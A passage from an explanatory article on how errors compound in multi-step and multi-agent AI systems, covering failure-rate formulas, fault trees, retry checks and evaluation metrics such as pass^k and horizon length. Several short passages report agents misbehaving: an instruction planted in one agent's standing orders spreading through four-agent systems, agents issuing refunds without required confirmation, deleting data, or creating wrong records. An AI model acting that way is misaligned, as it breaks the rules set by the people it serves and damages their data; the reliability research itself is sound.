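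The union bound is useful for setting targets. To get an exact list right 99% of the time, the ministry can divide the allowed 1% failure rate among 42 nodes and require an ε of at most 0.024% from each, or about one failure in 4,200 calls. This is sufficient however the nodes' failures depend on one another.

### What the root question needs

The ministry might not want a list. If it asks "did more than half of the hospitals meet the target?", the planner and the combining node still have to work, but many lookups can fail harmlessly. How many depends on how close the count is. The table keeps ε at 1% and assumes that each lookup error turns "met" into "missed" or the reverse:

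| Hospitals that really met the target | Chance that lookup errors change the answer | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 of 40 | 16% | 82% |
| 22 of 40 | 1.7% | 96% |
| 25 of 40 | less than 0.001% | 98% |

With 25 hospitals, nearly all the remaining failures come from the planner and the combining node, so better lookups would help very little. For the exact list, though, lookups would be the first thing to improve.

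The failure rate for "Did any hospital miss the target?" depends on the month's data, even when the tree and its nodes stay the same. If all 40 hospitals met the target, one false "missed" makes the answer wrong, so every node must be right and task accuracy is 66%. If five hospitals missed it, the lookups give the wrong answer only when all five of those nodes fail and the other 35 are right, which has a probability of about one in ten billion. A benchmark made up mostly of months when every hospital met the target would therefore show a much higher failure rate than one made up of months when some missed it.

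These questions cover the three basic shapes. With n independent parts, the failure rates are:

| What the task needs | Failure rate | For 40 lookups at ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All n parts | 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ | 33% |
| At least k of n parts | The chance of more than n − k failures | 0.75% for k = 38 |
| Any one part | εⁿ | 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The middle row is for a list in which the ministry accepts up to two wrong entries. With the planner and combining node included, its task accuracy is 97%, compared with 66% for the list that allows none. Allowing two mistakes in 40 improves task accuracy here about as much as cutting ε to less than a tenth of its value.

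But the tolerant specifications depend far more on errors being independent than the strict one does. Suppose 30 hospitals met the target, and in one month out of a hundred an ambiguous instruction makes 12 of those lookups return "missed". The system then reports 18 and tells the ministry that fewer than half met the target. The formula for independent errors gives this outcome a probability of less than one in a trillion, when the actual probability is 1%. Majority votes among copies of a node also depend on the copies' errors being independent.

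### The size of a tree

Suppose that every question above the leaves splits into b subquestions, and the leaves are d levels below the root. With one node per question, the number of nodes is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

A binary tree with nine levels below the root has 1,023 nodes. If all of them must succeed and ε is 0.1%, the tree succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Adding another level roughly squares that probability, to 13%, because two trees of the old size must now succeed. If splitting and combining take separate calls, as they do for the hospitals, the original tree's 1,023 questions need 1,534 nodes, and its success rate falls from 36% to 22%.

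If every node were required, Christiano's ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people would need an ε of about 6 in ten billion to succeed half the time, and no person is that reliable.

An early experiment with a language model shows both why splitting tasks is appealing and how performance collapses as the tree gets deeper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had GPT-3 simplify nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. The group also tested branched functions, each defined by several calls to the function below it, with GPT-3 doing both the splitting and the recombining.

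| Depth | Nested arithmetic: accuracy | 100% minus accuracy | "Mistakes" | Branched functions: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.35% | 33.65% | 33.78% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 60.55% | 59.28% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 82.80% | 79.61% | 0.9% |

Splitting the task was more accurate than answering directly at every depth. Direct accuracy was 15.4%, 4.4% and 1.6% on the nested expressions, and it stayed below 3% on the branched functions.

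EleutherAI defines "mistakes" as the proportion of steps that are incorrect, and concludes from their rise that individual steps became too hard for the model. But these figures can't be node failure rates. If each of three steps failed independently 79.61% of the time, fewer than 1% of the answers would be right, not 17%. The figures almost match the share of wrong final answers, so they probably include inherited errors or count whole responses. They therefore aren't evidence that individual steps got harder. The steps may well have got harder anyway, since the share of malformed responses rose from 4.5% to 46.25%, often because of unbalanced brackets.

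The branched results fell faster with depth, as expected when the number of nodes grows exponentially. If depth 1 takes one function evaluation, depths 2 and 3 take three and seven, and the product law predicts accuracies of 22%, 1.1% and 0.003%. GPT-3 did much better than that. One plausible reason is that all the nodes in a problem share the same function definitions, so a problem with easy numbers is easy throughout.

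### Fault trees and shared nodes

Real systems mix these shapes. For example, a report may need every chapter, while a figure in it may need only one of three sources. Reliability engineers model such mixtures with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how failures spread upwards. The root is the failure of the system, the leaves are basic failures with known probabilities, and gates connect them. An AND gate fails when all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails when any of them does. A task that needs all its parts is therefore an OR gate, because it fails if any part fails.

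A single pass up the tree, starting at the leaves, gives the failure rate at the root. The failure probability at an AND gate is the product of its inputs' failure probabilities. At an OR gate, it is 1 minus the product of the inputs' success probabilities.

The method gives the wrong answer when two branches share a node. *Fault Tree Reliability Analysis via Squarefree Polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses the example of a small aircraft that crashes only if both engines fail. Each engine fails if its rotor fails (probability 0.4) or if there is no fuel (0.3), and the plane has one tank. Working upwards, each engine fails with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and both fail with probability 0.58² = 0.336. The correct probability is 0.412. The upward calculation is wrong because it treats the engines as if they had separate tanks.

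The remedy is to leave the shared node as a symbol until the branches are combined. With F for "no fuel", each engine's failure probability is 0.4 + 0.6F. Multiplying the two gives 0.16 + 0.48F + 0.36F². Both factors of F refer to the same event, so F² equals F, and the total is 0.16 + 0.84F. Putting in F = 0.3 gives 0.412.

The naive calculation is too optimistic for the aircraft, because the shared tank undermines the redundancy of two engines, but it is too pessimistic for a task that needs every part. In the version of the hospital system with a 43rd node that looks up when the clock starts, all 40 lookups use that node's answer. A branch-by-branch calculation counts the node 40 times and predicts an accuracy of 44%, which would be right for a pure tree, in which every branch looks up the definition for itself. The true figure is 0.99⁴³, or 65%, so sharing the node makes an exact list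 more likely. For the question about more than half of the hospitals, sharing is a danger because one mistake in that node can spoil 40 answers.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that the computing time stays linear in the size of the tree if the number of shared nodes is bounded, but that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large tree. Engineers also use shared nodes to represent dependence between basic failures that tend to happen together, by adding the common cause to the diagram as its own node. This works well for an ambiguous instruction, but not for a blind spot that all copies of a model share, because nobody knows to add it.

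### Trees that grow as they run

The hospital planner always writes 40 questions, but in many systems the model decides how far to split the task, so the number of nodes N varies from run to run. Task accuracy is then the average of (1 − ε)ᴺ across runs, which is higher than (1 − ε)ᴺ calculated at the average N. For example, if half the runs use 10 nodes and half use 74, the average is 42 nodes. At ε = 1%, task accuracy is 69%, while using the average of 42 in the formula gives 66%.

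The gap can be enormous. Suppose each node splits its question in two with probability q and otherwise answers it, and all nodes are required. The success probability s then satisfies

s = (1 − ε) × (1 − q + q s²)

because the node itself must work and, if it splits, so must two trees of the same kind. At q = 0.45 the average run has 10 nodes and 93% of runs succeed with ε = 1%. At q = 0.5 the average size is infinite, because a few runs become gigantic, yet 87% of runs still succeed. Above 0.5 some runs never stop, so a real system needs a cap on depth. The equation also assumes that large trees have the same ε as small ones. That is doubtful, since hard questions probably need more splitting and also fail more often at each node.

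*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) studies a different loss in irregular trees, the findings that a node drops when it summarises. If every node with b inputs keeps each one with probability 1/b, it passes on one finding on average, and so does the whole tree, whatever its shape. The paper checks this on 20,000 random irregular trees. Real agents keep more than that, but the paper estimates from records of their work that each extra level of agents loses about 46% of the findings. This estimate counts a search result as lost even when the agent had no use for it, so it isn't a failure rate.

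He also explains why a wide tree of agents is no safer than a narrow one. An agent's children work on different subtasks, so none can replace another. In the classical theory of unreliable circuits, by contrast, a gate's inputs are redundant copies, so more inputs help to correct errors.

On He's account, depth helps because the root reads less. Suppose each item it reads has a 2% chance of being wrong. A root that reads 100 findings has a 13% chance of reading no errors, while one that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance. The 82% figure assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If any wrong finding spoils its summary, the figure drops to 13%, so depth helps in this way only if the lower nodes filter out errors.

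Deep trees are rare in the records that He examined. Of 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8% started a subagent, and no subagent started one of its own.

### Keeping the parts that worked

A task with 1,000 required nodes at ε = 1% runs without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. Starting over after each failed run would take roughly 23 million calls on average. With a perfect check after every node, the system could keep each correct result and redo only the failures, which would take about 1,010 calls.

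A paper from October 2026, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works out what an imperfect check does to this saving. The system tries each of N steps up to R times, keeps the first result that passes the check, and gives up if none does. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, both for steps whose inputs are correct. Then

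P(every kept result is correct) ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α)]ᴺ

More attempts shrink ρᴿ but don't change α, so once R is large enough, the product law applies again with α in place of ε. In Liu and colleagues' example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and α is at most 0.02%. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

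In the hospital example, if ε is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of errors and passes 99% of correct outputs would reduce α to about 0.1%. The list would then be exactly right about 96% of the time instead of 66%. This would take, on average, less than one extra node call per run, plus the checks themselves.

The bound requires α to hold at every step, not just on average. If the lookup node always reads the wrong column of hospital 17's return, every accepted answer for that hospital is wrong, so α there is 100%. Retrying doesn't help, because each retry gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer.

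The paper's experiments do not test the bound. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. On average, a single attempt solved both problems 8.2% of the time. At the largest number of attempts, which was up to 128, at least one attempt solved both problems for 33.3% of the pairs. In a separate test, four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 57.2% of the time when they saw an answer to the first, compared with 36.2% when they did not. This gain is weak evidence that reusing results helps, because the first answer was no use for solving the second problem and the instructions also differed between the prompts.

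### When one good branch is enough

Some tasks are searches that need only one successful attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 attempts, that chance is above 99.99% when p is 1 in 1,000, and still 63% when p is 1 in 10,000. An agent that fails 999 times out of 1,000 is therefore more than good enough for a search with this many attempts, although it would be useless as one of the ministry's lookup nodes.

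The system also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose one of 10,000 attempts is right, and the checker accepts it along with 1% of the wrong ones. The system would then have about 100 wrong answers and one right one, and choosing among them at random would succeed about 1% of the time. For a search on this scale, the checker's false positive rate matters more than almost anything about the agents.

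Mathematics has good enough checkers, such as the proof assistant Lean. Suppose 10,000 agents each try to prove an open conjecture in Lean's formal language. Failed branches would use computing time but could not make the result wrong. The product law would still apply within the successful branch, since a proof needs every step to be right, but Lean would check those steps. One success would not be enough to determine p, and the attempts would not be independent if the agents built on each other's work.

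The hospital list has no such checker. If the ministry ran ten thousand copies of the system, it would have many lists and no easy way to tell which of them is exactly right.

### Measured effects of topology

These formulas hold ε fixed and change only the structure, but in practice the structure also affects how well each node works. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They gave each arrangement about the same total number of tokens, so having more agents left less reasoning for each one. In "independent" teams, agents never communicated, and a final step only joined their outputs. "Centralised" teams had a coordinator that checked the work, "decentralised" teams debated among themselves, and "hybrid" teams used both a coordinator and debate.

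| Arrangement | Task accuracy | Failure rate relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The factors in the last column are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues made from the text of the runs. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53% of the time and 17.2 times that would be over 900%. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The values in the third column, which come from their average accuracies, are a little lower.

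*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) is an example of this confusion. It proves that n agents with separate subtasks and independent errors have a failure probability at most n times that of one agent, which is the union bound again. It then compares this result with the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used at most four agents, so a true ratio of 17.2 would have exceeded the bound.

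The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams raised accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game set in Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, centralised teams lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent teams reached only 17.0%. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each, so the pattern across tasks is more reliable than the individual figures.

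*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied topology more directly by planting one instruction in a single agent's standing orders in various four-agent systems and measuring how far its effects spread. The final rate was 100% in one chain and in two star-shaped systems, which have a coordinator in the middle, and 89% in another chain. This is a harsh test because such an instruction is more persistent than an ordinary error.

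Zhou, Zhang and colleagues dropped, delayed or altered individual messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). Their "sequential" system passed work from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, then to an agent that made the decision. In the "hierarchical" system, a supervisor delegated to the worker and checked the result. The "flat" system was the sequential one with a second route that carried the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In runs with these faults, the flat system succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

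Nearly all of that advantage came from faults in one place. When the message from the worker to the verifier was lost, the flat system's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', because the second route still carried the evidence. The difference was less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had the evidence, because, as with the aircraft's fuel tank, a second route doesn't help when the failure is upstream of both. The overall advantage also depends on the mix of faults, since five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, where the second route helps.

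Structure still mattered more than the choice of model. On the same set of faulty runs, switching to the flat system rescued 19 to 27% of the failures, while switching between the three models rescued at most 4.5%. The second route helped less with messages that looked valid but had some of the evidence missing or altered. Failures that gave no immediate signal made up 19% of all failures in the sequential system and 52% of those that remained in the flat one. In a smaller follow-up, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on every route at once, and the flat system failed in all 18 runs.

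## Ways to score a whole run

Suppose the ministry's system misreads the return from hospital 3, corrects that mistake, and then delivers a list with one wrong entry, for hospital 17. The run fails if the ministry needs an exact list and succeeds if it accepts up to two wrong entries. If each hospital is scored separately, the run scores 97.5%. If every step has to be right, the run would have failed even with a perfect list, because the system first misread the return from hospital 3. Researchers use all of these rules, and the choice between them can reverse the ranking of two systems.

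### Final answers and correct steps

*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of runs whose final output is right. It needs only one label per run and gives full credit to a run that recovered from its errors.

If an agent changes its environment, a run can be scored by checking the environment's final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle, and the agent uses tools to read and change the shop's records. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's messages contain the required figures. The score doesn't otherwise depend on how the agent words its replies or the order in which it looks things up.

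This check passes some runs that broke the rules. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could get full marks even if it issued the return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Wang and colleagues warn that a run scored as solved can have deleted data.

A run can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. For example, a lookup node might read the wrong column and still correctly answer "met" because the values in both columns meet the target. That success is poor evidence that the node will be right next month, when only one of the values may meet the target. A system can also be right by chance, especially when there are few possible answers. If it tossed a coin to answer "did more than half of the hospitals meet the target?", it would be right half the time.

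*All-steps-correct accuracy*, which Sinha and colleagues call task accuracy, is the share of runs with no mistakes. It excludes correct answers reached by luck, but it counts a run that corrected its only mistake as a failure.

If the test compares steps with a reference solution, a correct run that used different steps can also fail. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, passes a conversation only if the agent made every reference tool call with every reference parameter and obtained every reference output. But this test measures only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made, so an agent could make all the required calls, add a harmful one, and still pass.

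### Partial credit and prefix accuracy

*Partial credit* is the share of a task's parts that a run gets right. It suits tasks whose parts are useful on their own, such as listing hospitals, and it can distinguish between weak systems that would all score zero if only fully completed tasks counted. It is misleading when the parts are worthless without the rest. For example, an agent that writes an email and attaches the report but never sends it would get most of the credit without completing the task.

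*Prefix accuracy* at step i is the share of runs in which the first i steps are all correct. Plotting it step by step shows where runs fail. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated company in which 11 agents in six departments each had their own tools and permissions. Some tasks had three stages, each with its own instruction and starting agent. In "workflow" tasks the agents changed company records, and in "approval" tasks they judged requests against written policies. The table gives average prefix accuracy across models. Dividing each figure by the previous one (or by 100% for the first stage) gives the probability of passing that stage after passing all earlier ones. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the *hazard rate*, the probability of failing at that stage after passing all earlier ones.

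| Stage | Workflow: prefix accuracy | Workflow: hazard rate | Approval: prefix accuracy | Approval: hazard rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.3% | 23% | 61.4% | 39% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 21% | 30.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 60% | 22.3% | 26% |

The two kinds of task had similar success rates but failed at different points. Workflow tasks usually failed at the last stage, where an agent often had to send emails, schedule a meeting and hand the remaining work to a colleague. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the calendar tool an email address instead of the calendar's name, got an error message, and continued without creating the meeting.

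The runs that reach a late stage come disproportionately from stronger models and easier tasks, so that stage should look easier than it is. The workflow hazard rate still nearly tripled. For approval tasks, the fall from 51% to 26% may partly reflect which runs were left, and it is based on fewer than 20 tasks.

Partial credit and whole-task accuracy ranked two models in opposite orders in the same study. On the 40 three-stage workflow tasks, Qwen3.5-122B passed 68 of 120 stages but finished only 6 tasks, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B passed 63 stages and finished 9 tasks. The larger model more often got through the early stages, then tried to do a colleague's part of the last stage without the necessary tools. A difference of three tasks is too small to show which model is better, but a company that pays only for finished work would rank them differently from one that values each stage.

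The gap between stage accuracy and task accuracy (78% against 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) doesn't by itself show that errors accumulate, though Yu and colleagues also take it as a sign that they do. They mark every stage after a failed one as failed, so stage accuracy is the average of the three prefix accuracies and can never be lower than the last one, which is task accuracy.

An individual agent's score also depends on errors made by earlier agents. The agent that maintained the company's knowledge base passed 64.4% of the time when it started the task and 34.4% when the human resources agent started it. Missing or incomplete instructions from earlier agents caused many of the extra failures.

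### Horizon length

*Horizon length* is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level s, usually 50%. Sinha and colleagues derive it from step accuracy under two assumptions: every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the system never corrects an error. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

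H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the 50% horizon about tenfold. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −ε, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

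A 50% horizon is convenient for comparing systems but a poor guide to what a user can safely delegate, because half of the runs at that length fail. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, a user who needs 99% success can delegate only one step.

Small errors in p also cause large errors in H. If measured step accuracy is 99.5%, give or take 0.4 points, the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 77 to 693 steps. Running tasks of different lengths avoids this problem and doesn't require constant accuracy. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, accuracy fell as runs went on, so a horizon calculated from the first step would have been too long.

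Horizons measured in steps are hard to compare across tasks, because a step may be a single addition or an afternoon of programming. METR, a non-profit evaluator, instead measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person.

### How recovery can reverse a ranking

Two systems each attempt a 50-step task. System A has a node accuracy of 0.99 and never repairs an error. System B has a node accuracy of 0.97 and repairs 80% of its errors before a later step uses them. A finishes correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. At each step, B leaves an unrepaired error with probability 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, so it finishes correctly with probability 0.994⁵⁰, or 74%.

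| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node accuracy | 99% | 97% |
| All 50 steps correct at the first attempt | 61% | 22% |
| Correct final answer | 61% | 74% |
| 50% horizon if every step must be correct | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 50% horizon if repaired errors don't count | 69 steps | 115 steps |

A scores higher on step accuracy and all-steps-correct accuracy, but B completes more tasks. B completes more tasks than A once it repairs more than two-thirds of its errors, because it then leaves fewer than one unrepaired error per 100 steps. B's horizon is five times as long when recovery counts, so a reported horizon means little unless the report also states whether recovery counts.

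A may still be the better choice when mistakes have immediate effects, because it makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per run and B makes 1.5. For example, if the agent sends a message to the wrong person, no later repair can recall it.

Real repairs also take time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps, and only about half of those end free of errors. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of removing it, about 60% avoid failure and nearly all of those end free of errors. The rates are invented, but the model shows why the speed of recovery matters as well as the share of errors that a system eventually repairs.

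### Running the same task several times

Two metrics describe repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks. If a reliable checker can pick out a successful run, as with a formal proof, pass@k measures what a user can get from k attempts. For a help desk, pass^k is more relevant, because each customer gets one attempt and the company needs that attempt to work for every customer.

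The average success rate doesn't determine either metric. The table shows three sets of tasks on which a system succeeds 60% of the time on average:

| How the 60% comes about | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 97% | 13% |
| Half the tasks succeed 90% of the time, half 30% | 88% | 33% |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, 40% never do | 60% | 60% |

If a system succeeds on 60% of attempts and every task is equally risky, pass^4, the chance that it succeeds on all four attempts at a task, is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. If it always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, pass^4 is 0.60. In the second case, but not the first, a company can give the system only the tasks it always solves, provided it can recognise them in advance.

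To estimate the metrics, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates, which the researcher then averages over tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 32%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. Each run must start from the same clean state, because an agent that has already cancelled an order can't be tested fairly on cancelling it again.

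τ-bench introduced pass^k in June 2024. The best model of the time, gpt-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. That was a striking drop, though 0.612⁸ is only 2%. The gap between 2% and roughly 25% means that the tasks were far from equally risky, and that the agent solved some of them nearly every time. The setup also limited what could vary. The agent's sampling temperature was zero, which makes a model's choice of words nearly deterministic, so most of the variation probably came from the simulated customer.

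Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the benchmark's customer instructions, which they then fixed. Such a flaw can make a task fail every time, which limits the pass^k any model can reach.

Those early scores are now history. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a report by the company behind the benchmark, frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added a harder banking domain in which the agent must also search about 700 internal documents. Sierra gives these results for the banking tasks:

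| Model | Date | Average success | pass^4 | pass^4 ÷ average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 0.55 |

The May tests gave every model a standard choice of search tools, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. By the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. It doesn't report pass^k, and an average of 51.3% is compatible with any pass^4 from 7% to 51%. The newest scores therefore show that agents solve more of these tasks, but not how consistently.

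The last column of the table shows a consistency measure that *SEATauBench* (2026) uses for versions of the τ-bench tasks in Southeast Asian languages. A value of 1 means that every task that succeeds once succeeds every time. The measure should be reported with the average success rate, because an agent that solves the same 5% of tasks every time also scores 1. The ratio can also rise just because average success rises. If every task is equally likely to fail, the ratio equals the average success rate cubed.

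When the number of runs per task equals k, pass@k and pass^k together show what share of tasks a model solved always, sometimes, and never. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in software products and gives no partial credit, reports a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8% for Kimi-K3, based on three runs per task. Kimi-K3 solved 58.8% of the tasks in all three runs, 28.8% in one or two, and 12.4% in none. GPT-5.5 was 4.7 points behind on pass@3 but only 1.2 points behind on pass^3, so most of Kimi-K3's lead came from tasks it solved only sometimes.

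Repeating a task under the same conditions can't show what happens when conditions change. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises τ-bench for leaving out perturbed tasks and deliberate tool faults, and measures their effects separately from consistency.

### Stopping, harm and cost

Suppose that in 100 runs, system C gives the ministry 80 right lists and 20 wrong ones. System D gives it 75 right lists and 5 wrong ones, and in the other 20 runs it stops and asks a member of staff. C has the higher task accuracy, but the ministry can act on D's questions, while it may publish C's wrong lists without knowing they are wrong.

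Wang and colleagues recommend counting every attempted task and reporting completions, policy failures, escalations to a person and timeouts separately. They call a permitted refusal or escalation *safe termination*, which is neither a completion nor a violation. Reporting only the rate of wrong outputs would be as misleading as reporting only task accuracy, because a system that always stops would produce no wrong outputs. A refusal is sometimes the correct result. In one τ-bench task, the airline's policy forbids the flight change the customer wants, so the agent has to decline it and offer to cancel and rebook.

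*Harm-weighted failure* assigns a cost to each outcome and averages it over all runs. If a wrong list costs the ministry £10,000 and a question to staff costs £500, then over 100 runs each, C costs an average of £2,000 per run and D costs £600. D is cheaper whenever a wrong list costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a question.

The weights matter most when some failures do much more harm than others. Some agents in Yu and colleagues' company could not find the record they were supposed to update, so they created a new one and left the wrong entry in the database. Stopping would have caused a delay instead. Scoring rules can also treat certain harms as disqualifying. Artificial Analysis describes a test of legal work in which an answer that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, which is an invented claim that matters to the case.

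Rare, severe failures can account for most of the average cost per run and still not appear in a test. If one run in 10,000 destroys a patient register at a cost of £50 million, that adds £5,000 to the expected cost of every run. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of including no such failure.

*Cost per success* is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A system that costs £1 per run and succeeds half the time costs £2 per success, while one that costs £1.50 per run and succeeds nine times in ten costs about £1.67 per success. Wang and colleagues stress that the total must include failed attempts, recovery and human review. They cite a 2026 study by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, *READY or Not*, in which the accuracy of two systems without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its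 work and the other needed 29.6%.

### Steps required and steps taken

Steps can be counted in two ways when calculating a failure rate per step. The *required length* of a task is the number of operations it takes when nothing goes wrong. The *realised length* is the number a particular run took. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation run.

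Suppose one system makes one error in 20 steps and stops. Another takes 80 steps on the same task, makes two errors, and spends 60 of those steps checking and retrying without result. Dividing errors by steps taken gives 5% for the first system and 2.5% for the second, so the second has half the error rate even though it made twice as many errors. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" is an extreme case. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming itself and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. If a judge marked only those two as errors, the run would have a step accuracy of 98%, even though the agent achieved nothing.

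Charting success by realised length can also make long tasks look harder than they are. Suppose 100 runs attempt the same 20-operation task. Eighty runs go smoothly and succeed in 20 steps. The other 20 get stuck and take 80 steps, and five of these eventually succeed. The chart would show 100% success at 20 steps and 25% at 80, wrongly suggesting that the extra length caused the failures, when those runs were long because they got stuck.

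Comparing systems by errors per task, or grouping runs by the number of steps the task requires, avoids both problems. The number of steps each run actually took is still worth reporting, because the user pays for every step.

### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often is the result right? | Final-answer accuracy | A lucky guess, a wrong method or a harmful action leads to the right result |
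| How often does nothing go wrong on the way? | All-steps-correct accuracy | The system repairs its errors, or takes a valid route that the reference lacks |
| At which stage do runs fail? | Prefix accuracy | The runs that reach late stages are easier than average |
| How much of the work gets done? | Partial credit | The finished parts are useless without the rest |
| How long a task can the system handle? | Horizon length | The user needs more than 50% success, or accuracy changes along the run |
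| Can k attempts produce one success? | pass@k | Nobody can tell which attempt succeeded |
| Does the system succeed every time? | pass^k | Conditions in use differ from those in the test |
| Does the system stop when it should? | Separate rates for success, failure, safe stopping and timeout | Someone reads one of the rates without the others |
| How much damage do failures do? | Harm-weighted failure | The costs are guesses, or the worst failures are too rare to appear in the test |
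| What does a good result cost? | Cost per success | The total leaves out human review or the harm from failed runs |

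## How one error changes the chance of the next

The horizon formula assumes that each step fails with the same probability, whatever happened before. A well-known argument that language models can't write long correct answers rests on the same assumption. But an error may make later errors more likely, and systems repair some of their errors.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued at a New York University debate in March 2023 that an autoregressive model's answer is less likely to be correct the longer it gets. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each on the tokens before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer out of the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. In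 a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

The slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

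The chain rule gives a similar product without assuming independence: (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eₜ is the chance of leaving the tree of correct answers at token t after staying in it until then. The product shrinks exponentially if the eₜ stay above some fixed positive level, but not if they fall fast enough. For example, if e is 1% for the first 100 tokens and halves every 100 tokens after that, the chance of a correct answer levels off at about 13%.

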